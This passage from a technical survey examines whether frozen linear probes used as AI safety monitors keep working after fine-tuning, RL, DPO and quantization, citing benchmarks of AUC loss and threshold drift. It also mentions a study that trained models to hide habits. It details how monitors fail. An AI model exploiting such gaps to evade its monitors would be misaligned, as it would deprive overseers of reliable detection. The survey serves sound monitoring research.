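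Counting the coordinates that enter or leave the outlier group is a poor measure of how far the activations moved. With a cutoff of 3, a coordinate whose average rises from 2.9 to 3.1 counts as a change, while one that rises from 50 to 80 doesn't, because it was already in the group.

In a separate run, Jha and colleagues used GRPO to further train a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, then compared activations before and after on identical tokens. Relative to its original size, the outlier group of coordinates changed less than the remaining coordinates. But a frozen probe's output depends on absolute changes. A 2% change in a coordinate of size 50 moves it by 1, whereas a 20% change in a coordinate of size 1 moves it by only 0.2.

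The GRPO update rule offers a partial explanation for the stability of the outliers. For each sampled answer i there is a direction s_i in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely. Leaving out a scaling factor, GRPO's first step from a group of answers follows

Σ (R_i − R̄) s_i,

where R_i is the reward of answer i and R̄ is the group's average. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which gives them weights of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. Any part of s_i that is the same for all four answers cancels. Good grammar, for instance, may be common to right and wrong answers, and GRPO then has little tendency to change whatever produces it. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every demonstrated token, so nothing cancels. Jha and colleagues note that the argument isn't strict, because answers can share activations without sharing the directions s_i.

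They also found that the outlier coordinates occupy nearly the same subspace in correct and incorrect answers, while the subspaces of the other coordinates overlap less. In another experiment, they froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used GRPO to train only a multiplier for each coordinate after each layer. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 64.5% to 70.0% when they trained all the multipliers, and to 69.4% when they kept the outliers' multipliers fixed. Training only the outliers' multipliers gave 65.1%, compared with 67.5% for a matched set of other coordinates. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve mathematical reasoning with little direct change to the outliers.

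These results come from small models and mostly from mathematics tasks. The measurements of outlier membership and drift cover only Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the multiplier experiment used a different model. RLHF or supervised fine-tuning on chat data might change other coordinates.

### Effective rank rises under SFT and DPO and falls under checkable rewards

Anisotropy can change even if the list of outliers stays the same. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. They took the last layer's activation at the last token of each text and computed the covariance matrix of these activations. If p_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, then

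effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The effective rank is d when all d directions have equal variance, and 1.38 when two directions hold 90% and 10% of the variance.

A single direction can dominate the effective rank. Suppose one of 4,096 directions holds half the variance and the others share the rest equally. The effective rank is then 128. If that direction's share rises from 50% to 60%, the effective rank drops to 55, even though the other 4,095 directions still share the rest equally. A large fall in effective rank therefore doesn't show that most directions have changed.

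Li and colleagues tracked effective rank in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built from Llama-3.1-8B in three successive stages. The rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper gives the values for these stages only in plots. For pretraining, it reports a two- to threefold expansion in one phase, followed by a contraction.

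The fall in effective rank during reinforcement learning accompanied a narrower range of answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning solved more problems than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the findings don't establish that the lower effective rank caused the narrowing.

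They point out that the DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example. Such losses train a model to separate matching from non-matching examples, and earlier work on images found that they increase the number of directions in use.

These trends may not hold for every model. The three stages came from one training pipeline, and the reinforcement learning started from a model whose representations DPO had already expanded. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same type of loss as pretraining, and the effective rank both rose and fell during pretraining. The measurements after pretraining come from the last layer, whereas monitors usually read middle layers, though Li and colleagues checked intermediate layers during pretraining and found the same phases.

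When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten directions reduced it to 15.5%. These results seem to contradict the importance of outlier dimensions, but zeroing the outlier coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B ruined its predictions.

The two experiments removed different parts of the activations. The covariance matrix measures variation around the average, so a large value that is the same for every text doesn't contribute to it. The rule of Jha and colleagues selects coordinates by their average, and zeroing them removes that constant part as well. LLaMA2 similarly depends on the constant part of its massive activations but not on their variation. The experiments also differed in the number of layers and the tests used, which may also contribute to the different results. Still,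 a coordinate's average can change greatly without affecting the effective rank, and the effective rank can change while the outlier rule selects the same coordinates.

### Weight spectra barely change

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared weights instead of activations in 12 training chains. Each chain starts with a pretrained model of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and includes one or more later training stages.

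They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ give the strength of the connection between each pair. Qi and colleagues express an update ΔW in the coordinates of the original matrix,

P = Uᵀ ΔW V,

and split it into three parts. The diagonal of P is "reshaping", which strengthens or weakens existing connections. The off-diagonal part is "rotation", which connects input directions to different output directions. "Routing" is whatever lies outside the directions in U and V, and it exists only for matrices that aren't square.

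For example, suppose a matrix multiplies its first input direction by 3 and its second by 1. Changing the 3 to 3.3 is reshaping. Making the second input direction also contribute 0.2 to the first output direction is rotation.

The singular values hardly changed. In all the training steps that Qi and colleagues examined, the cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training averaged at least 0.9999. This measure is lenient because the largest singular values dominate it and it would stay at 1 if every singular value grew by 10%. Qi and colleagues therefore also report the largest change in any of a matrix's singular values, divided by its top singular value and averaged over matrices. The table gives this figure for several chains, along with the size of the update relative to the original weights. Its last column gives the change in stable rank, which is the sum of the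 squared singular values divided by the square of the largest.

| Model and training step | Relative size of update | Largest singular-value change | Change in stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.9% | 0.08% | +0.04% |
| Llama-3-8B, then RLHF | 0.1% | 0.01% | −0.03% |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 0.25% | +0.07% |
| Mistral-7B, then DPO | 0.7% | 0.03% | +0.02% |
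| DeepSeekMath-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 0.24% | +0.05% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, then GRPO | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| MiMo-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 18.9% | 1.60% | +3.21% |
| MiMo-7B, then reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.03% | −0.03% |
| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning only | 0.2% | 0.02% | −0.02% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 29.0% | 8.63% | −1.49% |
| Qwen3-8B, then reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

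Supervised fine-tuning usually changed the weights far more than the reinforcement learning or DPO that followed it. The size of the update, rather than the training method, could therefore explain the finding that supervised fine-tuning reshuffles outlier dimensions more than GRPO does.

A small change to a model's weights can greatly change its behaviour. Reinforcement learning alone changed MiMo-7B's weights by 0.2% and raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 9.6% to 49.7%.

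According to Qi and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning updates only 5% to 30% of parameters across seven algorithms. Activations in the layer a probe reads can still change even if that layer's weights don't, because earlier layers may have changed.

To test which part of the update matters, Qi and colleagues then removed only the reshaping part. In 24 of the 25 training steps that had improved the mathematics score by at least one point, the resulting model scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. In the exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 lost 20.3 points. It often reconsidered its answer repeatedly without finishing, and used the word "Wait" 172 times per answer on average, up from 46.

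In most cases, though, there was little reshaping to remove. A random update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would put about 0.02% (1/4,096) of its squared size on the diagonal. The reported share was at most 0.1% for most reinforcement learning steps, compared with 20% for the distilled Qwen model and 15% for the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of equal size lowered it by 15.2. This comparison is better evidence that reshaping is unimportant, but it comes from a single chain.

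Another comparison suggests that the training data may matter more than the method. For Qwen3-14B, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with matched data and computation produced rotations with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to each other. Other pairs of independently trained models had cosine similarities between 0.003 and 0.146.

The 0.98 needs checking, however. Both Qwen3-14B updates have a relative size of about 8% and a largest singular-value change of 1.29%. A GRPO run on Qwen3-8B for a different task has almost the same figures. If training had started from a different checkpoint than the one used for the comparison, the difference between those checkpoints would appear in both updates and make them look alike. *GRRR* doesn't test this possibility.

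Stable singular values are only weak evidence that a monitor will keep working after training. If training rotates U and leaves Σ and V unchanged, the layer's output rotates but its singular values stay the same, so a frozen probe could fail. The results of Qi and colleagues fit this kind of change better than a broad stretching of directions, but they measured only weights, not how far the activations rotated.

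The feed-forward matrix that writes to the residual stream has more inputs than outputs, so its output directions normally already cover the whole stream. Its "routing" part changes which internal signals the layer writes and where in that space it writes them, without necessarily adding new directions.

### The measured drift depends on the layer and the prompts

Studies of BERT-era models found that fine-tuning affects later layers more than early ones. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B, but only for some inputs.

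To compare the base model with its instruction-tuned version, they found the ten nearest neighbours of every text in a set, using the cosine similarity of activations in a given layer of each model. They then computed the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. If seven of a text's ten neighbours are the same in both models, the agreement for that text is 0.7.

The two models agreed closely at corresponding layers throughout the network on ordinary web pages, but much less in the later layers on prompts designed to test instruction following. The comparison covers all of the model's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning or of a particular kind of reinforcement learning.

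A drift test on web text could therefore miss changes that affect a monitor in use. Requests for malware or medical advice are instructions and resemble the data used to train chat models. A probe in an early or middle layer might avoid some of this drift, but one model pair isn't enough to choose a layer.

Agreement between neighbours also differs from agreement between probe scores. Applying the same rotation to all activations preserves every cosine and neighbour but can ruin a frozen probe. Adding the same vector to every activation can change the neighbours while leaving the probe's AUC unchanged. A few outlier dimensions with large values may also determine which texts count as neighbours.

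### Does reinforcement learning narrow or diversify activations?

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite of the contraction in Tülu. It compares four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after further training on mathematics or code. The further training used GRPO for two pairs, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older reinforcement learning method) for one, and DPO for one.

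They estimated the importance of each connection between the parts of a model. Such a connection carries an output O, from an attention or feed-forward part, to a later state H of the residual stream. Its estimated importance is

−∇_H L · O,

where L is the model's loss on the text it generated and ∇_H L is the gradient of that loss with respect to H. This approximates how much the loss would rise without the connection.

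The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the longest answer length tested. The second GRPO pair has no result at this length because the computation ran out of memory. Entropy measures how varied the importance values are. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate, and is 0 for a normal distribution.

| Model and training method | Average importance (×10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
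|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO and GRPO strengthen and diversify activity inside the model, while DPO has weaker or inconsistent effects. Short answers showed some exceptions, which mostly disappeared as the answers grew longer.

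"Activation intensity" is their name for the average importance, which multiplies an output by a gradient, so it can rise because the gradient grew, even if the activations did not. The effective rank in Tülu describes how final-layer activations vary between texts. A model could therefore use more of its internal connections while its final activations vary along fewer directions.

Zhang and colleagues used problems that both models had solved, with answers of similar length, but each model processed its own answer. Part of the difference may therefore come from the text rather than the model. Measuring drift requires giving both models identical text. The two papers studied different models, so they don't show that a single training run has opposite effects.

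### Human preferences and checkable rewards need separate evidence

The contraction in Tülu may not extend to RLHF, because the reward in that study came from programs that checked the answers. DPO learns from preferences, but it raised the effective rank, and it uses neither a separate reward model nor answers sampled throughout training. The PPO model in the study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. Its reward came from a learned model that graded each step of a mathematical solution, which is different from judging which answer people prefer or just checking the final result.

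The evidence on RLHF itself is more limited and leaves unclear how RLHF alone affects anisotropy or outlier dimensions. In Llama-3-8B, RLHF changed the weights by only 0.1% and left their singular values almost unchanged. Massive activations persisted in the LLaMA2 chat models, but those models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues didn't track an RLHF stage, and Jha and colleagues compared outlier membership only for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO.

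### Why these measurements can't show whether a probe fails

None of these measurements alone can show whether a frozen probe still works, because none of them involves the probe's weights w.

If all activations were rotated by 90° in a plane containing the probe's direction w and a direction that carries no class signal, a probe with an AUC of 0.92 would drop to 0.5. The effective rank and every text's nearest neighbours would stay the same. The outlier dimensions and massive activations would also stay the same if both directions had zero weight on the coordinates where those occur.

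Conversely, suppose training adds a large amount of variation, unrelated to harmfulness, in a direction perpendicular to w. The effective rank may change sharply, new outlier dimensions may appear, and each text may have different neighbours, but the probe would still give every prompt the same score as before.

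## Controlled experiments with frozen probes and low-rank fine-tuning

In a controlled experiment, researchers fine-tune the base model themselves, then test the frozen probe on the fine-tuned model. They choose the training data and method, so they can compare updates that differ in only one respect. Duan's benchmark, published in June 2026, covers the widest range of updates.

### How Duan's benchmark works

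Duan started from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fitted linear probes for four monitors:

- Harmfulness: harmful and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a moderation dataset.
- High-stakes: synthetic prompts from matched templates, which describe high or low stakes on the same topics.
- Privacy: texts with and without personal information.
- Refusal-compliance: prompts from XSTest, a dataset that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar.

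Despite its name, the refusal-compliance monitor has labels that describe the prompt rather than the model's answer, so they stay valid after an update.

Each dataset had up to 1,000 examples, of which Duan used 70% for fitting and the rest for testing. The probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For each model, monitor and layer, Duan fitted five probes on different random subsamples of the training data.

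Duan tested twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization. Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on safety behaviour such as refusals, and on rewriting text to remove personal information. The other four were merged versions of these three adapters and a QLoRA adapter trained for safety.

A cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe seed. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520.

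A cell was eligible if the probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 on the base model, and all 2,520 were. Duan called a drop in AUC large if it was at least 0.05, and called a probe unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70. A probe that falls from 0.99 to 0.93 has a large drop but remains usable. Every unusable probe also has a large drop, because its AUC started at 0.75 or higher.

### Fine-tuning does far more damage than quantization

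| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

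None of the 840 quantization cells produced an unusable probe. The contrast with fine-tuning held when Duan varied the cutoff for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07. The rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every type of fine-tuning. LoRA hurt probes at most depths, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers.

The fine-tuning percentages are less precise than the number of cells suggests. The 720 LoRA cells come from only six adapters, three per model, each tested with many probes. Duan calculates the 95% interval for the LoRA rate, 40% to 47%, as if the cells were independent, so the interval is too narrow for predicting the rate with a new adapter.

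The table also doesn't show that QLoRA is worse than LoRA, because the QLoRA row includes only safety training, while the LoRA row averages over three kinds of training data.

### Privacy probes suffer most

The next table pools all twelve updates. Each monitor has 630 cells.

| Monitor | Median AUC on base model | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Median change in recall at 5% false positives | Large drops | Unusable |
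|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% | 0% |

Quantization cells make up a third of these cells but account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, 82% to 86% of privacy probes had a large drop.

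Recall can fall much more than AUC. The high-stakes probes typically lost only 0.014 of AUC but nearly 12 points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The recall figure is noisy, though, because a 1% rate allows only one false alarm among about 150 negative test prompts, so one unusual prompt can determine the threshold.

Part of the gap between monitors comes from their different starting AUCs. Suppose two probes have normally distributed scores, and fine-tuning reduces the separation d′ of each by a quarter. A probe that starts at an AUC of 0.848 falls to 0.78, while one that starts at 0.993 falls only to 0.97. Only the first fall counts as a large drop. The threshold for an unusable probe favours strong probes even more, and 77% of the unusable probes were privacy probes.

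Duan suggests two other reasons why privacy probes degraded. Personal information is a narrow, surface-level feature, which may occupy low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Some of the adapters were also trained to handle personal information differently. That training can't be the whole explanation, because the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under every update in a subset of three, including safety training. Privacy probes in *NeuroFilter* (2026) also lost accuracy at most layers when transferred from Qwen2.5-7B to its general instruction-tuned version, although they remained accurate at several later layers.

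The fine-tuning data mattered more for harmfulness probes, which degraded mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 after privacy training. Developers who fine-tune a model on refusals therefore have particular reason to distrust a harmfulness probe trained beforehand.

### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

Duan fitted new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, recovering a median of 98% of the lost AUC. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new one would reach 0.948 at that rate. The result points to drift, because the new probes would have done little better than the old ones if fine-tuning had erased the signal.

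This is good evidence against widespread erasure, but it doesn't rule out erasure in particular cells. Recovery could be much poorer in some cells despite the 98% median, and a new probe may have picked up a different feature that correlates with the labels. Duan also found that realignment restored the original probes without any labels, which is consistent with the information surviving fine-tuning.

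High recovery doesn't show what kind of drift occurred, because a new probe would recover the AUC whether the activations rotated or a noisy coordinate grew. Duan suggests that low-rank updates may rotate the activations, but the benchmark doesn't measure which directions moved or whether outlier dimensions were involved.

Three further checks tested whether the damage was an artefact of the set-up:

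- Merged adapters gave almost the same results as adapters applied at runtime. The median difference in AUC was zero, and the two sets of cells with large drops overlapped by 98%. Merging produces the same model up to rounding, so this rules out a numerical problem but adds no independent evidence.
- Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds. The median changes in AUC differed by at most 0.024. The damage wasn't due to one freak run, but 0.024 is still sizeable next to the typical LoRA loss of 0.037.
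- In 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Moving the probe to the response didn't avoid the problem.

Duan tested only two models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, which is limited evidence for a general rule. Duan also used six fixed layers, whereas a developer would normally pick the layer where the probe works best. Several later studies tested other models, layers and training data.

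### A partial replication

Bakker and Louizos (2026) report the closest replication in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They fitted probes on XSTest at the same six layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the average change in AUC.

| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
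|---|---|---|
| INT8 quantization | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| NF4 quantization | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.081 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.051 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.048 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.058 |

Fine-tuning again did more damage than quantization, although quantization noticeably affected the 3B model, mostly at one layer. QLoRA wasn't consistently worse than LoRA when both used the same kind of training data, so Duan's higher rate for QLoRA may reflect the safety data rather than the quantized base.

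The results also cast doubt on Duan's ranking of monitors. The refusal-compliance monitor, which uses the XSTest dataset, barely changed in Duan's benchmark, but Bakker and Louizos's probes on the same dataset lost 0.05 to 0.10. Some of the difference may arise because Bakker and Louizos report averages, which a few bad layers can pull down, while Duan reports medians. The adapters were also trained on different data. Still, Duan's figures don't justify exempting a refusal-compliance monitor from testing.

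Bakker and Louizos also tried a probe that reads the angles between a prompt's activations and those of about 300 reference prompts, using all six layers together. On the 7B model, this frozen probe lost at most 0.012 after fine-tuning, which is further evidence that the signal had survived.

### The request and the end of the template

A chat template adds tokens after the user's request to mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these. Duan's probes read activations at the end of the formatted prompt. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that probes at this position are fragile.

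Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on ordinary data: three instruction datasets, school mathematics problems and medical questions. Most of the 138 resulting models were trained with rank-16 LoRA, and 18 with full fine-tuning. None of the training data was designed to make the models less safe, yet 84 of the models had what the paper calls "weakened refusal", meaning that the share of harmful requests they complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

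The harmfulness probes were fitted on the original models and then frozen. The table compares a probe at the last token of the request with one at the last token of the template. Separation is d′ as a share of its value in the original model.

| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Median separation kept, refusal weakened | 103% | 38% |
| Median separation kept, refusal not weakened | 101% | 87% |
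| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, refusal weakened | At most 3% | Median of 39% |
| Lowest AUC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |

The activations at the request moved, and in the models with weakened refusal they typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. But this barely affected the separation along w, so the probe kept working. Full fine-tuning gave the same result at the request, and slightly greater losses than LoRA at the end of the template.

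At the last token of the template, activations for harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while those for harmless requests stayed where they were. The probe kept less separation there in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). A probe at this token may be partly detecting whether the model is about to refuse, even if its labels describe only the request. However, some of the loss is not specific to harm, since a probe for request length also kept only 58% of its separation there in the models with weakened refusal.

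By Duan's criteria, none of these probes would count as having a large drop, even at the end of the template, possibly because the harmful and harmless requests were so easy to tell apart. A probe that starts with a d′ of 8 and keeps 38% of it still has an AUC of 0.98. Duan's harmfulness probes started at a median AUC of 0.946, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3, and keeping 38% of that would leave an AUC of 0.73. The two studies' AUC figures could therefore differ greatly even if fine-tuning reduced d′ by a similar proportion in both.

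Cao and colleagues found the same contrast between the two tokens on requests from other sources, where the probes were weaker to begin with. Moving a harmfulness probe to the end of the request therefore looks promising, but the study doesn't show that this would also protect a privacy or high-stakes monitor.

### Good ranking with many more false alarms

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, addressed two other features of Duan's design by choosing the best layer on the original model and freezing the threshold as well as the probe. Duan measured recall at fixed false-positive rates, but not how many false positives an old threshold produces after the update.

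They trained Mistral-7B with LoRA on each of three datasets for 25, 100 or 400 steps, which gave nine runs. Their probe averaged the activations over all prompt tokens. At layer 12, which they chose for the probe, the median change in AUC across the runs was only about −0.009. When they averaged the AUC over the five probes they fitted, no run met Duan's criteria for staleness.

The small losses may be partly, but probably not entirely, due to the choice of layer. Across all the layers tested, Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 4% of the probes whose false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Averaging over tokens may also have helped, since a probe that averaged over the request kept at least 90% of its separation in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Shire and Kim do not explain why their results differ from Duan's, because the model, data and training also differed.

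The old threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, did much worse. The table compares 25 steps of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| | Alpaca | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Typical factor by which the false-positive rate missed 1%, over all layers | 1.6 | 10 |
| Highest average false-positive rate at any layer | 1.6% | 21% |
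| Change in recall at layer 12 | +4 points | +27 points |
| Average movement of harmless prompts at layer 12 | 29 | 51 |
| Part of that movement along w | −0.04 | +2.1 |

The last two rows measure movement in standard deviations of each coordinate on the original model. Both updates moved the activations a long way, almost entirely at right angles to w. But after safety training, the small movement along w pushed many harmless prompts over the threshold. Developers could see a nearly unchanged AUC while false alarms rose tenfold.

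For all three datasets, the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after only 25 steps, so more training didn't do more damage. Each dataset had only one training run per length, so random variation between runs may have affected this pattern. The third dataset, HH-harmless, contained some of the test prompts, which makes its results less reliable. It also produced the largest average fall in AUC at the chosen layer, 0.047, just short of Duan's criterion for a large drop. Duan applies that criterion to each probe separately, and one of the five probes in that run met it, with a fall of 0.055.

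### Fine-tuning on harmful answers

A model can learn to comply with harmful requests without losing the information that they are harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three code models on harmful data until they complied with most harmful requests. New probes still had an AUC above 0.97 in the late layers. Fine-tuning therefore didn't erase the information for that task, but this result doesn't show whether probes trained before fine-tuning would still have worked.

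Frozen probes have had mixed results after such training. Cao and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found little change in the harmfulness signal at the request. They also report that a 2026 study by another group tested a frozen probe at the end of the template and found that it still ranked inputs largely as before, but its original threshold no longer worked. Both results match the pattern that Cao and colleagues found after harmless training.

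### When fine-tuning changes what the model believes

A frozen probe's AUC can also fall because fine-tuning has changed which claims the model treats as true. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. They made four versions of each model, each with a different habit.

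Nutter and colleagues' probes came from the original models and distinguished true from false statements about subjects such as translations and cities. The researchers then applied them to statements about whether various people, companies and objects exist. On Qwen, the AUC for telling real things from fictional or made-up ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65, which makes that probe unusable by Duan's criteria.

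But the fine-tuned Qwen models had begun to treat invented things as real. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the average probability they gave to an invented thing being real rose from 6% to 60%. Nutter and colleagues then trained the models to hide their habits, using transcripts in which the assistant doesn't readily show them. The average probability fell back to 12%, and the frozen probe's AUC rose to 0.91. The probe may therefore have been tracking the models' beliefs correctly. A new probe trained on facts about the world could miss the change in those beliefs by using some other feature that still separates real from invented things.

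The Llama models fit this account less well. Their average probability for made-up things rose from 21% to 71%, but the probe's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The gap between its average scores for real and made-up things shrank from 29 percentage points to 11, so a fixed threshold could have failed even though the probe ranked them almost as well as before.

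## Quantization, outlier dimensions and the place where a probe reads

Quantization did little damage to the frozen probes in Duan's benchmark, but the benchmark didn't include every kind of quantization. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with outlier dimensions. Some add a little rounding error but keep the activations in their original coordinates. Others rescale or rotate the activations, which can make a frozen probe useless even though the model's answers stay the same.

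### One large value sets the step for all the others

The simplest scheme rounds every number to a whole multiple of a step Δ. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, give the step for N bits as

Δ = max|x| / (2^(N−1) − 1).

In 8-bit rounding, the step size is the largest number divided by 127, so an outlier enlarges the step for every number rounded with it. The table shows three ordinary activations rounded to 8 bits, first with an outlier of 60 and then without it.

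| Original value | Rounded with the outlier (Δ = 0.472) | Rounded without it (Δ = 0.0094) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.198 |
| −0.7 | −0.472 | −0.699 |
| 1.2 | 1.417 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 60 | |

The outlier keeps its exact value, but the ordinary activations lose most of their precision. With 4 bits, the step would be 60/7, or about 8.6, and all three ordinary values would become 0.

In the models that Xiao and colleagues examined, outliers were about 100 times larger than most activations, which left ordinary coordinates only two or three of the 256 levels. Using a separate step size for each token doesn't help, because the outliers occur in the same coordinates on nearly every token. In OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, per-token step sizes cut average accuracy on four tasks from 69.5% to 32.9%. A separate step size for each coordinate kept accuracy at 69.4%, but fast 8-bit hardware can't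 use this method because it adds up the coordinates before it rescales the result. Weights vary much less in size, so methods that round only the weights largely avoid the problem.

### Keeping outliers in 16 bits

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) splits each matrix multiplication in two. It uses 16 bits for coordinates with any value above 6 in magnitude and 8 bits for the rest, which hold more than 99.9% of the values. It then adds the two results in 16 bits. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such outlier coordinates. In the 13-billion-parameter model, simple 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08; with the split, it was 12.45.

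This method doesn't change the coordinates that a probe reads. Each layer's output returns to its original units before the model adds it to the residual stream, so rounding error is the only change to the probe's input. If the errors in different coordinates are independent with standard deviation e, they add noise with standard deviation |w|e to the score. For a probe with d′ = 2, noise a tenth as large as the spread within a class lowers the AUC only from 0.921 to 0.920.

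### Moving scale from activations to weights

SmoothQuant divides coordinate j of a layer's input by a factor s_j and multiplies the matching weights by s_j, which leaves their product unchanged. The factor is

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α),

where X_j stands for the coordinate's values on calibration text, W_j for the weights that multiply it, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose an outlier coordinate peaks at 64 and its weights at 0.25. Then s_j is 8/0.5 = 16, and both now peak at 4. For an ordinary coordinate that peaks at 1, with the same weights, s_j is 2 and both peak at 0.5. The gap between the two coordinates has shrunk from a factor of 64 to a factor of 8.

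Xiao and colleagues usually build the division into the parameters of the preceding layer. In Llama-type models, according to *SmoothQuant+* (2023), the layer preceding the feed-forward part is a normalisation layer. It rescales a copy of the residual stream and leaves the stream itself unchanged, so a residual-stream probe still reads the old coordinates. A probe on the normalisation layer's output reads x_j/s_j and needs the weights w_j s_j. The exception is a layer whose input comes directly from a residual addition. Xiao and colleagues suggest scaling the residual branch in that case, so developers should check for this before they reuse a residual-stream probe.

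### Rotating the residual stream

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) instead spreads each outlier over all coordinates. It multiplies the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix Q, a randomised Hadamard matrix whose entries all have absolute value 1/√d. In a stream of d = 4,096 numbers, an outlier of 60 then shifts each new coordinate by only 60/64, or 0.94. If the other values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest coordinate drops from 60 to about 4.5, and the 8-bit step from 0.47 to about 0.035.

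Before rounding, the model's outputs stay exactly the same, because Ashkboos and colleagues fold Q into the weights. Matrices that write to the stream include the rotation, and matrices that read from it undo the rotation. The normalisation in between divides each vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The normalisation layer's own scale factors g would get in the way, so they first move into the next weight matrix. For the matrix that computes attention keys, the whole change is

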